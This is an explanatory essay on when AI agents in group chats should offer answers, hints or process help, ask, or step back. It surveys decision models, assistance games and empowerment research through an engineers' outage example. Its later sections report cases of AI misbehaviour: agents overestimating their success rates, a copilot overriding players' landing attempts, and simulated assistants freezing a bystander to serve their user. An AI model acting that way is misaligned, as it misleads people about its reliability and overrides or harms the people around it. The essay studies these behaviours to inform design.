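# When an AI agent should help a group solve a problem and when it should step back

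## What an agent in a group has to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that can act or speak without someone prompting it each time. Developers now put such agents into team chats and meetings, where the agents follow the conversation and can join in. An agent will sometimes have useful information before the people do, and it must then decide whether to share it, ask if anyone wants it, or leave the problem to the group. Research on this choice comes from computer science, the psychology of small groups, and studies of professional meeting facilitators. Much of the computer science concerns software that serves one person at a time, and groups raise additional difficulties.

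Suppose five engineers maintain the payment software for an online shop. Some payments have begun to fail, and the engineers are using a shared chat to work out why. The agent in the chat can read the messages, the system's logs and the record of recent changes. Four of the engineers suspect the network. The fifth, who joined the company three weeks ago, has asked whether anyone changed the settings last night, and nobody has replied. Someone did shorten the time the payment software waits for its database, and the first failure came eleven minutes later. The agent is fairly sure that this change is the cause, but the timing could be a coincidence.

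It has six options:

- Give the answer: name the settings change and show the log entries that point to it.
- Give a hint: suggest that someone compare the time of the first failure with the record of changes.
- Offer process help: list the theories so far, or point out that a question has gone unanswered.
- Ask what the group wants: its view of the cause, or more time to look.
- Stay silent for now, and speak if an engineer asks or if fifteen minutes pass without progress.
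- Leave the chat.

A contribution is anything the agent adds to the group's work. Content help means ideas, facts or solutions that bear on the problem, such as the answer and the hint. Process help concerns how the group works and leaves the solution to the people. Stepping back means withholding a contribution the agent could make, so that people work on the problem themselves. Temporary withdrawal means stepping back with a stated condition for returning, such as the fifteen minutes above.

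Working systems already combine several of these options. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent for meetings that checks the conversation against a document it received beforehand. When someone misstates a fact from the document, the agent gives the group a few turns to notice. If nobody does, it speaks at the next opening or, in another mode, raises a virtual hand and waits for someone to call on it. On a set of synthetic meetings, it stayed silent in 97% of the cases where the group had corrected itself. The engineers' agent has a harder job because it can't check a claim about what caused the failures against a document, and nothing in the chat can settle the question until somebody runs a test.

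### Process help is not neutral

Process help looks like the safer choice, and there is some evidence for it. In *Meeting Facilitation*, Miranda and Bostrom (1999) compared the two kinds of help in meetings, long before AI agents could offer either. Process facilitation improved the meetings on measures such as participation and conflict, while content facilitation made them worse. People were more satisfied after better meetings, but the quality of the groups' decisions did not change, so the result is of limited use to anyone who cares mainly about finding the fault.

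People who work with AI tools seem to have a similar preference. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes 15 workshops in which 82 people, working in small teams, listed the possible benefits and harms of an AI product. An early version of the researchers' tool posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, and participants found it intrusive; one called it "patronising". The researchers then rebuilt it to respond on request. It helped participants most by sorting their ideas into groups, and they generally wanted to think up the ideas themselves, at least at first. These were teams of strangers on a task with no single right answer, and five colleagues trying to fix a broken payment system may be less protective of their ideas.

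The two kinds of help are also hard to separate in practice. *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems* describes a paradox in which a facilitator is supposed to improve how a group decides without deciding for it, but doing so takes influence that changes what the group decides. If the engineers' agent reminds the chat that nobody has answered the newcomer's question, it is offering process help. But the reminder is in effect also a hint, because the agent knows where the question leads and chose it over the other unresolved points in the conversation.

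### Why a group differs from a single user

A message in the engineers' chat interrupts five people rather than one, and they may all be at different points in their thinking. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, measured how far group members agree on the right moment for a message. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four, about a research question or a trip, and then write factual messages that could have helped the discussion. Group members then marked where in the conversation each message belonged. The whole group would have accepted at least one of the same moments for 77% of the 384 messages, but everyone picked the same best moment for only 30%.

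The researchers also replayed the conversations turn by turn to 15 AI models and had each model choose when to deliver the message. In 46% of cases, the models spoke before any member would have welcomed it. Nearly 93% of the justifications in their written reasoning were based on the message's relevance to the current turn, and almost none were based on a comparison with waiting. Some of this is due to the difficulty of the task, since outsiders who tried it live were too early 40% of the time. The engineers' agent could make the same mistake, because its finding is relevant to every message in the chat. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an agent should speak at all. Participants wrote the messages to be useful, and only 44 of 1,091 judgments were that a message should be left out.

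Members also want different things. The engineer on call wants the payments working again. The team lead may want to see how the newcomer handles a real fault, and the newcomer may want a chance to be right in front of everyone, or may just want the incident to be over. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (Jannach, Delić and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about groups that use software to choose a film or a holiday. Members can differ in their preferences and in what they consider a good outcome, and they need to see the process as fair. The essay favours software that acts as a facilitator while the members talk mostly to each other.

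With a single user, the agent can ask what the user wants and act on the reply. In the chat, the first engineer to type "just tell us" speaks for only one of the five people there. The others may go along because they agree or because objecting would be awkward; as Jannach and colleagues note, people in groups adapt their choices to what they think the group expects. A team lead can decide who works on the repair, but it is less clear that the lead can decide whether a colleague gets to work the problem out. In many groups nobody has the authority to speak for everyone, so an agent that treats one reply as the group's answer in effect lets whoever replies first decide for the rest.

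An agent also has to consider how it affects the way people treat one another. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* describes an experiment in which groups of three people played a game with a robot that made vulnerable remarks, made neutral remarks or said nothing. People with the vulnerable robot talked more, and most of the extra talk was in response to each other. Groups with the silent robot shared the talking time less equally than the others. A silent agent is still present and may affect the group, which is one reason to treat staying silent and leaving as separate options.

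According to *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, a robot's supportive remarks drew out contributions from people outside a team's in-group but suppressed supportive behaviour within the in-group. If something similar holds in a chat, an agent that keeps encouraging the new engineer might give the other four less reason to do it, though this is a guess from one experiment with a physical robot. Studies differ on whether people communicate more or less when they work with an AI. Teams in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) communicated less often and more briefly with an AI teammate than all-human teams did. People paired with an AI in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) sent 56% more messages than people paired with another person, but all of those messages went to the AI.

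### Free-riding and production blocking

An agent can reduce or worsen two long-standing ways that groups waste their members' effort. One is free-riding, in which members leave the effort to others. The other is production blocking, in which people lose ideas while waiting for a turn to speak.

In *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) investigated why people who brainstorm together come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In one experiment, students in groups of four sat in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another member was talking. Some groups had to wait until the lights were off before speaking. Those groups averaged 38 ideas if the members could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Groups whose members were free to ignore the lights averaged 103. Hearing other people's ideas made no significant difference,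 so the waiting itself seems to have caused the loss. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with thinking up the next one.

People need to take turns less strictly in a typed chat than in speech, but an agent can partly bring back the need to wait. In the workshops Govers and colleagues ran, discussion stopped while everyone read the early tool's long messages. An agent that speaks aloud makes others wait while it talks. This is a reason for the agent to give the engineers one or two lines rather than a full diagnosis, even when it has decided to give the answer.

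Free-riding was a minor cause in the brainstorming experiments. In the first experiment, whether students worked alone or in a group accounted for about 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and whether they expected individual or collective assessment accounted for about 8%. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people had little reason to leave the work to others because suggesting ideas takes so little effort. Searching through logs takes much more. Diehl and Stroebe also describe work by Kerr and Bruun, published in 1983, on tasks where only the best contribution counts. People who thought they were less able saw their own effort as dispensable and worked less. Finding a fault is similar, since one correct diagnosis is enough. The new engineer already has four more experienced colleagues, and an agent that has read every log gives the newcomer another reason to do less.

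Govers and colleagues extend the term free-riding to people who offload their thinking onto AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* provides some evidence of a shift in that direction, as people delegated 58% of the work to an AI partner, compared with 50% in all-human pairs. This is weak evidence about free-riding in groups, because giving work to a capable partner can be a sensible division of labour and because slacking is harder to hide in a pair than in a larger group.

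### Three goals, and what the agent should do under each

What the agent should do depends on what the group wants. The group may want a correct answer soon, members who can solve the next problem, or a result that its members can explain, defend and take responsibility for.

When customers are losing payments by the minute, the group needs a correct answer soon, so the agent should name the settings change straight away. Giving a hint or asking whether anyone wants help would waste time. The agent should still show the log entries and say how sure it is, because five hurried engineers who accept a wrong diagnosis could lose more time than the agent saved them. One participant told Govers and colleagues that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

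If the same fault occurs in a test copy of the system, no customer is affected. If the new engineer will also be on night duty alone next month, the agent has good reason to stay silent for a while. The new engineer has already asked the right question, and announcing the answer would end the search before anyone had followed that question up. If the group is still checking the network when the fifteen minutes run out, the agent could give a hint about the timing of the first failure, which would leave most of the work to the engineers. This approach assumes that people learn more from a search they carry out themselves, which experiments would have to test, since an hour spent on the wrong theory may teach the new engineer very little.

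The third goal matters most when the group has to live with the result. Suppose the engineers must decide on a permanent repair, explain the failure to the shop's bank and maintain the new design for years. The agent could start with process help, listing the competing theories and the test that would rule out each one. Once the engineers have put forward their own theories, it can add the settings change as another to test. Who had the idea first matters little here, as long as the five can reconstruct the reasoning without the agent. People may still care about authorship. "I don't feel very comfortable taking ideas from the AI," said one of the workshop participants, who wanted it to take notes and organise instead.

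Groups often have all three goals at once, and they do not always have to choose between them. The agent could give the answer while payments are failing, then step back the next morning and let the new engineer lead the review of what happened. Asking makes the most sense when the agent cannot tell which situation it is in and a short delay would do little harm. Leaving makes sense if the engineers have said they want to work alone, or if they have stopped searching because they expect the silent agent to step in eventually.

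### Two separate questions

The agent has to decide how to learn what the group wants. It can ask, watch what people choose, or follow an instruction the group gave it earlier. It also has to decide what should count in favour of stepping back, even when it could solve the problem. Possible reasons include what people learn, whether they stay able to act for themselves, whether the result is their own, and the chance that the agent is wrong.

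These are separate questions, and answering one leaves the other open. All five engineers might ask for the answer, but the agent would still have a reason to hold back if the newcomer needs to learn to fix faults before a month of solo night duty. Yet if the agent withholds an answer the whole group wants, it overrules them about their own work, even if it has an excellent theory of how engineers learn. In some designs, the agent speaks once the expected benefit passes a numerical threshold. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a benefit, which for the five engineers could be a working payment system by three o'clock or a colleague who can fix the next fault alone.

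## Decision models of speaking, asking and staying silent

In the late 1990s, Microsoft had a prototype called LookOut that read a user's email and helped with their calendar. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. Horvitz (1999) explained the rule behind that choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, and later models of when an agent should speak have extended it.

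### Horvitz's rule

The rule ranks actions by their expected utility. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If p is the probability that the user wants help, then:

- Expected utility of helping = p × (value of wanted help) + (1 − p) × (value of unwanted help)
- Expected utility of doing nothing = p × (value of silence when the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value of silence when the user doesn't)

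Helping becomes a better choice compared with doing nothing as p, the probability that help is wanted, rises. The two options are equally good at a value of p that Horvitz calls p*. The agent should help above p* and do nothing below it. Suppose silence has a value of 0 whether or not help is wanted, wanted help has a value of b, and unwanted help does harm h. The options are equal when pb = (1 − p)h, so p* = h / (b + h). If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, p* is 0.5.

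The values change with the situation. The threshold is higher when someone is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help does more harm then, and lower when someone is in a hurry, because they lose more if wanted help doesn't arrive.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user. A question usually does less harm than unwanted help, but it is worth less than giving help that the user wants. This often creates a middle range of probabilities in which asking is best.

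In an example with made-up numbers, the engineers' agent assigns a value of 10 to wanted help, −10 to unwanted help and 0 to silence. Asking subtracts 2, and the agent then helps only if the group says yes. If p is the probability that the group wants help, speaking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, and asking is worth 10p − 2.

| Probability that the group wants help | Speak | Ask | Stay silent |
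|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Asking is better than silence when 10p > 2, and speaking is better than asking when 20p − 10 > 10p − 2. The agent should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and speak when p is above 0.8.

If the loss of 2 from asking comes from five engineers losing 0.4 each, asking a group of ten the same question causes a loss of 4, and the asking band narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. At a loss of 5, the band disappears and the agent should either speak or stay silent.

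This calculation holds the other values fixed, but ten people may also gain more from a good answer and lose more from an unwanted one. If both values double along with the burden of asking, the band returns to 0.2–0.8. A large group is a reason to ask less often only if the burden of asking grows faster than these gains and losses.

### What a question is worth

The band closes at 5 because the answer is never worth more than that to the agent. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to questions in general. The agent works out the expected value of its best action now, then the expected value of its best action after each reply the user might give. The value of the question is the average of the values after a reply minus the value of acting now, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the penalty for asking. In the engineers' example, the reply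 is worth 5 when p is 0.5 but only 1 when p is 0.9, because at 0.9 the agent would speak anyway and would usually be right to. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the same choice using expected regret, the amount an agent can expect to lose by acting without the answer.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, using language models to estimate the probabilities. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They applied the same penalty to every question, although people probably mind the fifth question more than the first.

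If the engineers' agent would name the settings change no matter how they answered its question, asking has no informational value, though it might still be polite.

### Silence as a way to wait

Horvitz's formula compares the options at a single moment. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that offer unrequested help, treats it as a special case of a decision the agent faces repeatedly. An agent that stays silent can then watch what happens and speak later, so speaking now has to be better than waiting.

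Suppose that five more minutes of chat will show whether the engineers want help, and that the delay reduces the payoff by 1. At p = 0.5, waiting is worth 4, asking is worth 3 and speaking is worth 0. If the delay reduces the payoff by 3, waiting is worth 2 and the agent should ask. The AI models in *When Should AI Chime In?* almost never compared speaking with waiting, which may help explain why they spoke too early. LookOut simply based its delay on the length of the message, because its users spent longer on long messages before they accepted help.

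In Tang and colleagues' model, the agent also can't take an action that people haven't authorised, however large the expected benefit, and it can't infer permission from how people behave. The engineers' agent may be right that restoring the old setting would fix the payments, but unless someone has authorised it to change settings, it can only suggest the repair or ask for permission to make it.

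### What the group gains by trying

In the example above, silence is worth nothing. But a group that keeps working may find the answer, and its members may learn something along the way. The following inequality is an illustration of how much that would have to be worth, not a published result, and it assumes that the agent's answer is correct. It has four terms:

- S is the value of a solution.
- q is the chance that the group finds it alone.
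- D is the cost of the delay while the group tries.
- L is what the members gain by trying, such as skill they can use on the next fault.

If the agent gives the answer now, the group gets S. If the agent withdraws for good, the group can expect qS − D + L, so permanent withdrawal is better than answering now when L is greater than (1 − q)S + D. If the agent withdraws temporarily and supplies the answer if the group fails, the group gets S − D + L, so temporary withdrawal is better than answering now when L is greater than D.

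With S = 10, q = 0.7 and D = 1, the agent should withdraw permanently only if L is above 4, and temporarily only if L is above 1. If L is 2, it should step back temporarily but not permanently.

The condition for temporary withdrawal does not include the chance of success, q, because the group gets a solution either way. But q could still matter indirectly, since people with no hope of finding the fault may learn little from looking for it. The promise to return could also reduce L. Engineers who know that an answer is coming in fifteen minutes may just wait for it, so they learn nothing and the solution is still delayed. With these numbers, permanent withdrawal is better than temporary withdrawal only if the promise to return would reduce the group's learning by more than 3.

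### When several agents need the same person

A fixed penalty per question is a poor approximation when one person oversees several agents, because answering one question delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with dynamic programming, a method that finds the best decision at each step by working backwards from the end. Each agent in their model has one task and lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, do work that doesn't need the missing information, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, interruptions and answers, and the goal is to minimise the expected total.

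The assumptions are strong. Answers and successful searches are always correct, the agents know all the relevant probabilities, and no agent can act on a guess.

Once an agent has finished all its other work, its decision depends on how many searches have failed, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the missing information. Two thresholds are provably enough to describe the best policy. The asking threshold is the number of failed searches after which the agent sends its question. The stopping threshold is the number after which an agent that has already asked stops searching and waits for the person.

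The thresholds differ because an agent that has already interrupted someone can no longer avoid the penalty for doing so. In one example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, and an agent with a question pending stops searching after five failed searches. An agent that has not yet asked does so immediately if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

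An agent may ask a question sooner if it has other useful work to do while it waits for the answer, or if it can withdraw the question. In one case, allowing withdrawal raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75% but lowered the total cost. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it wastes people's time.

When several agents have questions for one person, which question the person should answer first depends on all the tasks. For example, suppose task A is urgent and its missing information is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent but its information probably isn't there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If there is also a task C, whose information only the person can supply, it is better to answer B first, because A's agent will probably find what it needs by searching, which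 leaves the person free to deal with C.

Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also ran it with real AI agents and a scripted human. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, its cost averaged 11% less than that of a policy that ignored competition between the agents, though the savings varied widely over ten trials. In the other settings, it saved 2.5% or less.

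The engineers have the opposite arrangement, with one agent and five people. The model also treats a question only as a demand on the person's attention, so in the model the person gains nothing from thinking about it. Still, one lesson applies fairly well to the engineers' agent, which can check more logs before it interrupts anyone and keep checking after it has asked.

### An experiment with selective advice

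Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a policy that withholds advice unless it predicts that the advice will help. They had 1,096 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk estimate how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant judged 50 defendants, giving an initial estimate before seeing any advice. Noti and Chen had trained the policy on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to predict when an algorithm would be more accurate than the person. The policy showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases, and the participant could then revise their own.

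Other participants always saw the advice, never saw it, or saw it at random. A final group saw it only when it really was more accurate, which was possible because the researchers knew what each defendant later did. The table gives the average accuracy of the final estimates, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| When participants saw the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
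| Always | 0.770 |
| When the policy predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was more accurate | 0.825 |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin, even though the policy's decision whether to advise was correct only 74% of the time. On this measure, the algorithm alone scored about 0.80, better than the people it was advising, but those people did better than the algorithm on a second measure that penalises large errors less.

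Participants who received selective advice adopted the exact advice 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those who always saw it. Better timing could account for some of the difference. But among people who received advice at random, those who saw it less often were also more likely to follow it.

The selective group also showed some signs of learning. Participants' initial estimates increasingly matched or beat the algorithm's, but Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement when they compared those estimates with what the defendants had actually done. People who always saw the advice began to imitate it. They almost stopped predicting zero risk, a prediction the algorithm never made, even though people's zero-risk predictions were unusually accurate.

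The overall scores don't show a trade-off between two kinds of error. With selective advice, participants wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. Which policy is better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

These were laypeople working alone, and the policy could compare each person's estimate with the algorithm's before deciding. The engineers' agent can do something similar by treating the network theory as the group's initial estimate. But it probably doesn't have thousands of past faults that would teach it when its own diagnosis is better than theirs.

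### Who supplies the values

LookOut came with a default value for each outcome, and its users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. Horvitz notes that any threshold implies a set of values, so users who set one directly are still choosing values. Suppose an agent can't ask questions, and a team tells it to speak only when it is at least 80% sure that they want help. The team is then treating an unwanted interruption as four times as bad as wanted help is good. Each of these models also has only one set of values, but the members of a group may disagree about what those values should be.

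Some systems decide whether to speak partly by predicting whether the person will accept the help. The one described in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) gives advice only when it predicts at least a 50% chance of acceptance. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses an acceptance threshold that falls as the user becomes more likely to need help. If false alarms and missed help count as equally bad, the threshold is 50% when the user certainly needs help and 67% when there is a 50% chance that they do.

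Acceptance is easier to observe than benefit, but people can accept help that doesn't benefit them. At three in the morning, tired engineers might accept the answer every time, including the newcomer who needs the practice. Tang and colleagues also point out that an agent sees how people react only when it speaks, so after staying silent, it may never find out whether it should have helped. An agent that learns from acceptance will therefore favour moments when people readily accept help.

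### When the agent overrates its answer

In Horvitz's rule, p is the probability that the user wants help. An agent could estimate p correctly and still give a wrong answer. Suppose the engineers' agent is right 60% of the time, and a wrong answer does as much harm as unwanted help. Wanted help is then worth an average of 2 rather than 10. Asking is never worthwhile, because it subtracts 2, as much as wanted help is worth. The agent should speak only if p is above 0.83. If it wrongly assumes that its answers are always right, it will ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8 and speak when p is higher.

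This matters because AI agents tend to overestimate themselves. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one agent estimated its success rate at 77% after attempting a set of tasks, when the true figure was 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances by 13 to 41 percentage points before starting tasks in a computer terminal. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), several leading models became less overconfident after seeing their past results and then made better decisions, though none fully corrected the problem. These results come from agents attempting tasks themselves, and agents might be better or worse at judging a diagnosis they offer to a group.

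Overconfidence also makes an agent too reluctant to step back. If its answer is correct with probability r, and a wrong answer has no value but does no harm, speaking now is worth rS. Withdrawing permanently is then better when L exceeds (r − q)S + D. With the earlier values, an agent that estimates r at 0.77 would withdraw only if L were above 1.7. If r is actually 0.22, the threshold is −3.8, so the group would be better off without the agent's answer even if its members learned nothing from the attempt.

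A more sophisticated threshold can't make up for bad estimates. Fu and colleagues compared several thresholds using estimates that did not match how often users needed help. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 81 out of 100 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed help. A threshold that adjusted to the estimated need scored 70, and one based only on how harmful each kind of error is scored 47. Until the engineers' agent has a record of how often it is right, a crude rule such as waiting fifteen minutes may work better for them than a calculation.

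### Why L is the hardest term to measure

The engineers can see when payments start working again, and the shop can count the sales it lost in the meantime. But the newcomer's learning will show only when a later fault occurs, and that fault may be very different from this one. Even then, nobody will know how the newcomer would have done if the agent had just given the answer. Measuring L requires comparing people who had help with people who didn't, once both are working alone.

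In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to design AI help that would maximise learning. They recorded 142 people making decisions about exercise prescriptions with different kinds of AI help. From this data they derived one policy to make people's decisions as accurate as possible and another to teach them as much as possible. They could score accuracy after every decision but could measure learning only with questions afterwards.

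In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy consistently improved decisions. People learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only if they were less inclined towards demanding mental work. The researchers attribute this limited effect partly to the weak signal and partly to the fact that no type of help reliably improved learning.

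L also differs between people. The newcomer might gain a lot from the search, while the engineer on call gains nothing and loses sleep. Comparing those gains with lost sales requires judging how much a colleague's future skill is worth today. Leaving L out because it is hard to estimate amounts to setting it at zero, and an agent that is sure of its answer would then never step back if waiting had any cost.

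Temporary withdrawal makes the decision easier, because the agent only needs to know whether L is greater than D. That is easy to judge when delay does almost no harm, as on the test copy, or a great deal of harm, as when payments are failing. In the cases in between, the engineers know better than the agent how much the practice is worth to them.

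## Theories of help that keep people able to act for themselves

An agent that doesn't know how valuable practice is to the engineers can try to infer this from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this problem as a game between a person and a machine, which researchers now call an assistance game.

### Assistance games

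In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and revises those probabilities as it observes what the person does.

Because the payoff is shared, the person has a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a sign of a strong preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each, and the robot understood that they had little preference, it would make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Similarly, an engineer who wants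 the newcomer to have a try may need to say so, even though saying it doesn't help fix the payments.

The payoff can depend on who does what as well as on the result, so the model can represent people who would rather find a fault themselves than be told the answer. Suppose a solution now is worth 10 and waiting loses 1. Trying first is worth an extra 4 to the engineers if they value solving the problem themselves, and nothing extra if they don't. If the agent gives a probability m that they value it, waiting is worth 9 + 4m, so the agent should wait only if m is above 0.25. This is the earlier condition for temporary withdrawal, with the agent's estimate of the engineers' gain in place of their actual gain.

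An agent that has a correct answer and has finished finding out what people want will therefore step back only if it can detect that they value solving the problem themselves, either for its own sake or for what they learn.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) provides some evidence that people's choices about what to hand to AI agents reflect how much they value taking part in the activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. This value is harder to detect in a chat, because engineers who keep searching may want to find the fault themselves or may not realise that the agent has an answer. If the agent's designer left the wish to do the work out of the list of possible preferences, the agent gives that wish a probability of zero, and nothing the engineers do will raise it.

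Assistance games are also hard to solve at a realistic scale. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier work as limited to small games, in which the person's preferences had about ten or fewer possible values and the goals were tasks such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for repeated interactions and guarantees that the average payoff approaches at least 63% of a theoretical optimum. It covers only one person and one assistant, although Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues had already extended the model to several people with different preferences in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020).

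### Empowerment as a substitute for knowing the goal

An agent could also help by increasing what people can do, without guessing what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or move the objects and let the person walk. Clearing the way is useful wherever the person is going, and it leaves them in control.

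Du and colleagues measure this kind of control with empowerment, which is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

- Empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is the state of the world afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

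If every sequence of actions has one certain result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states they can reach. An engineer who can bring about four different outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, one who can bring about two has 1 bit, and one who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0 bits. Randomness lowers empowerment, because an action with unpredictable effects gives the person less control.

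In the first experiment, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid, and an agent could move the heavy blocks in the way. When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, an agent that increased empowerment freed them in all 100 trials, and they reached the goal in an average of 4.8 steps. When an agent instead inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, the success rate was the same and the average fell to 2.6 steps. But if the real goal was missing from the agent's list, the person reached it only 55% of the time. In the failures, the agent put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no further evidence about the goal.

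Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot that couldn't see the site adjusted their controls. Players landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly to increase empowerment, compared with 17% with one trained without that goal. The copilot used the spread of the lander's positions across ten random continuations of the game as a rough substitute for empowerment. When the researchers gave this spread too much weight, the copilot overrode the player's attempts to land and hovered instead, because hovering keeps many options open.

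### From games to writing code

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced the maximum in the definition with "effective empowerment", the information carried by the actions a person actually takes. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate in complicated settings. The paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, increasing it guarantees people a higher minimum level of success on average. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. That is far from true of five engineers whose payments have stopped.

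The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a program trained by imitation in place of the human. They did not test it with real people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the agent used the new method, 69 when it moved at random and 5 when it used the method from *AvE*. In another kitchen, the agent learned to wait until the simulated human put an onion in a pot and then add one itself, following the human's lead even though another pot was nearly full.

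*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. An action can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action itself, so a programmer has little influence by typing a line that anyone could have predicted. The assistant should write that line and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

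To train such an assistant, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points. A language model estimated the probability of the continuation at each possible length, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. In simulations on 554 programming problems, another model acted as the programmer. It solved more than twice the share of problems with one assistant trained this way as it did with the best alternative.

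Eighteen people then used two assistants for 15 minutes each. One was trained to empower them, and the other was an untrained model that could suggest only short pieces of code. Participants preferred the empowering assistant 78% of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it.

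The threshold determines how much work the assistant leaves to the person. In the main simulations, a continuation needed a probability of about 80%. The human study used a threshold of about 6% because people in a pilot study liked it, so the empowering assistant still wrote a fair amount that it could not be sure of. The study is evidence that people preferred an assistant that stopped sooner, but it didn't test how well they programmed afterwards without help, so it doesn't show whether stopping sooner kept them capable.

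It is harder to say what an empowering agent would do for the engineers. Any of them can already restore the old setting, so a repaired payment system counts as a reachable state even if nobody knows how to get there. Telling them about the settings change is the help they need, but it would add nothing to their empowerment as Du and colleagues define it. Effective empowerment is based on what people do, so it does depend on what they know. But once the engineers know the cause, they will presumably all want to restore the setting, and such a predictable action carries almost no information. The measure could count the newcomer's future skill if it covered a period of months, but someone would then have to model how the newcomer learns.

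### One person's gain can be another's loss

These methods empower one person. Suppose the engineers share a test copy of the payment system and the agent works for engineer A. A can run two different tests and engineer B can run four. The agent then reserves the test copy for A, who can now run four tests and so goes from 1 bit to 2. B can only wait, and goes from 2 bits to 0. The agent has succeeded by its own measure, although B has lost twice as much as A has gained.

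Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) used simulations to measure how often helping a user disempowers a bystander. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they had with an assistant that acted at random.

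| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows, where they had the most power. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistants had less reason to freeze it, since their calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

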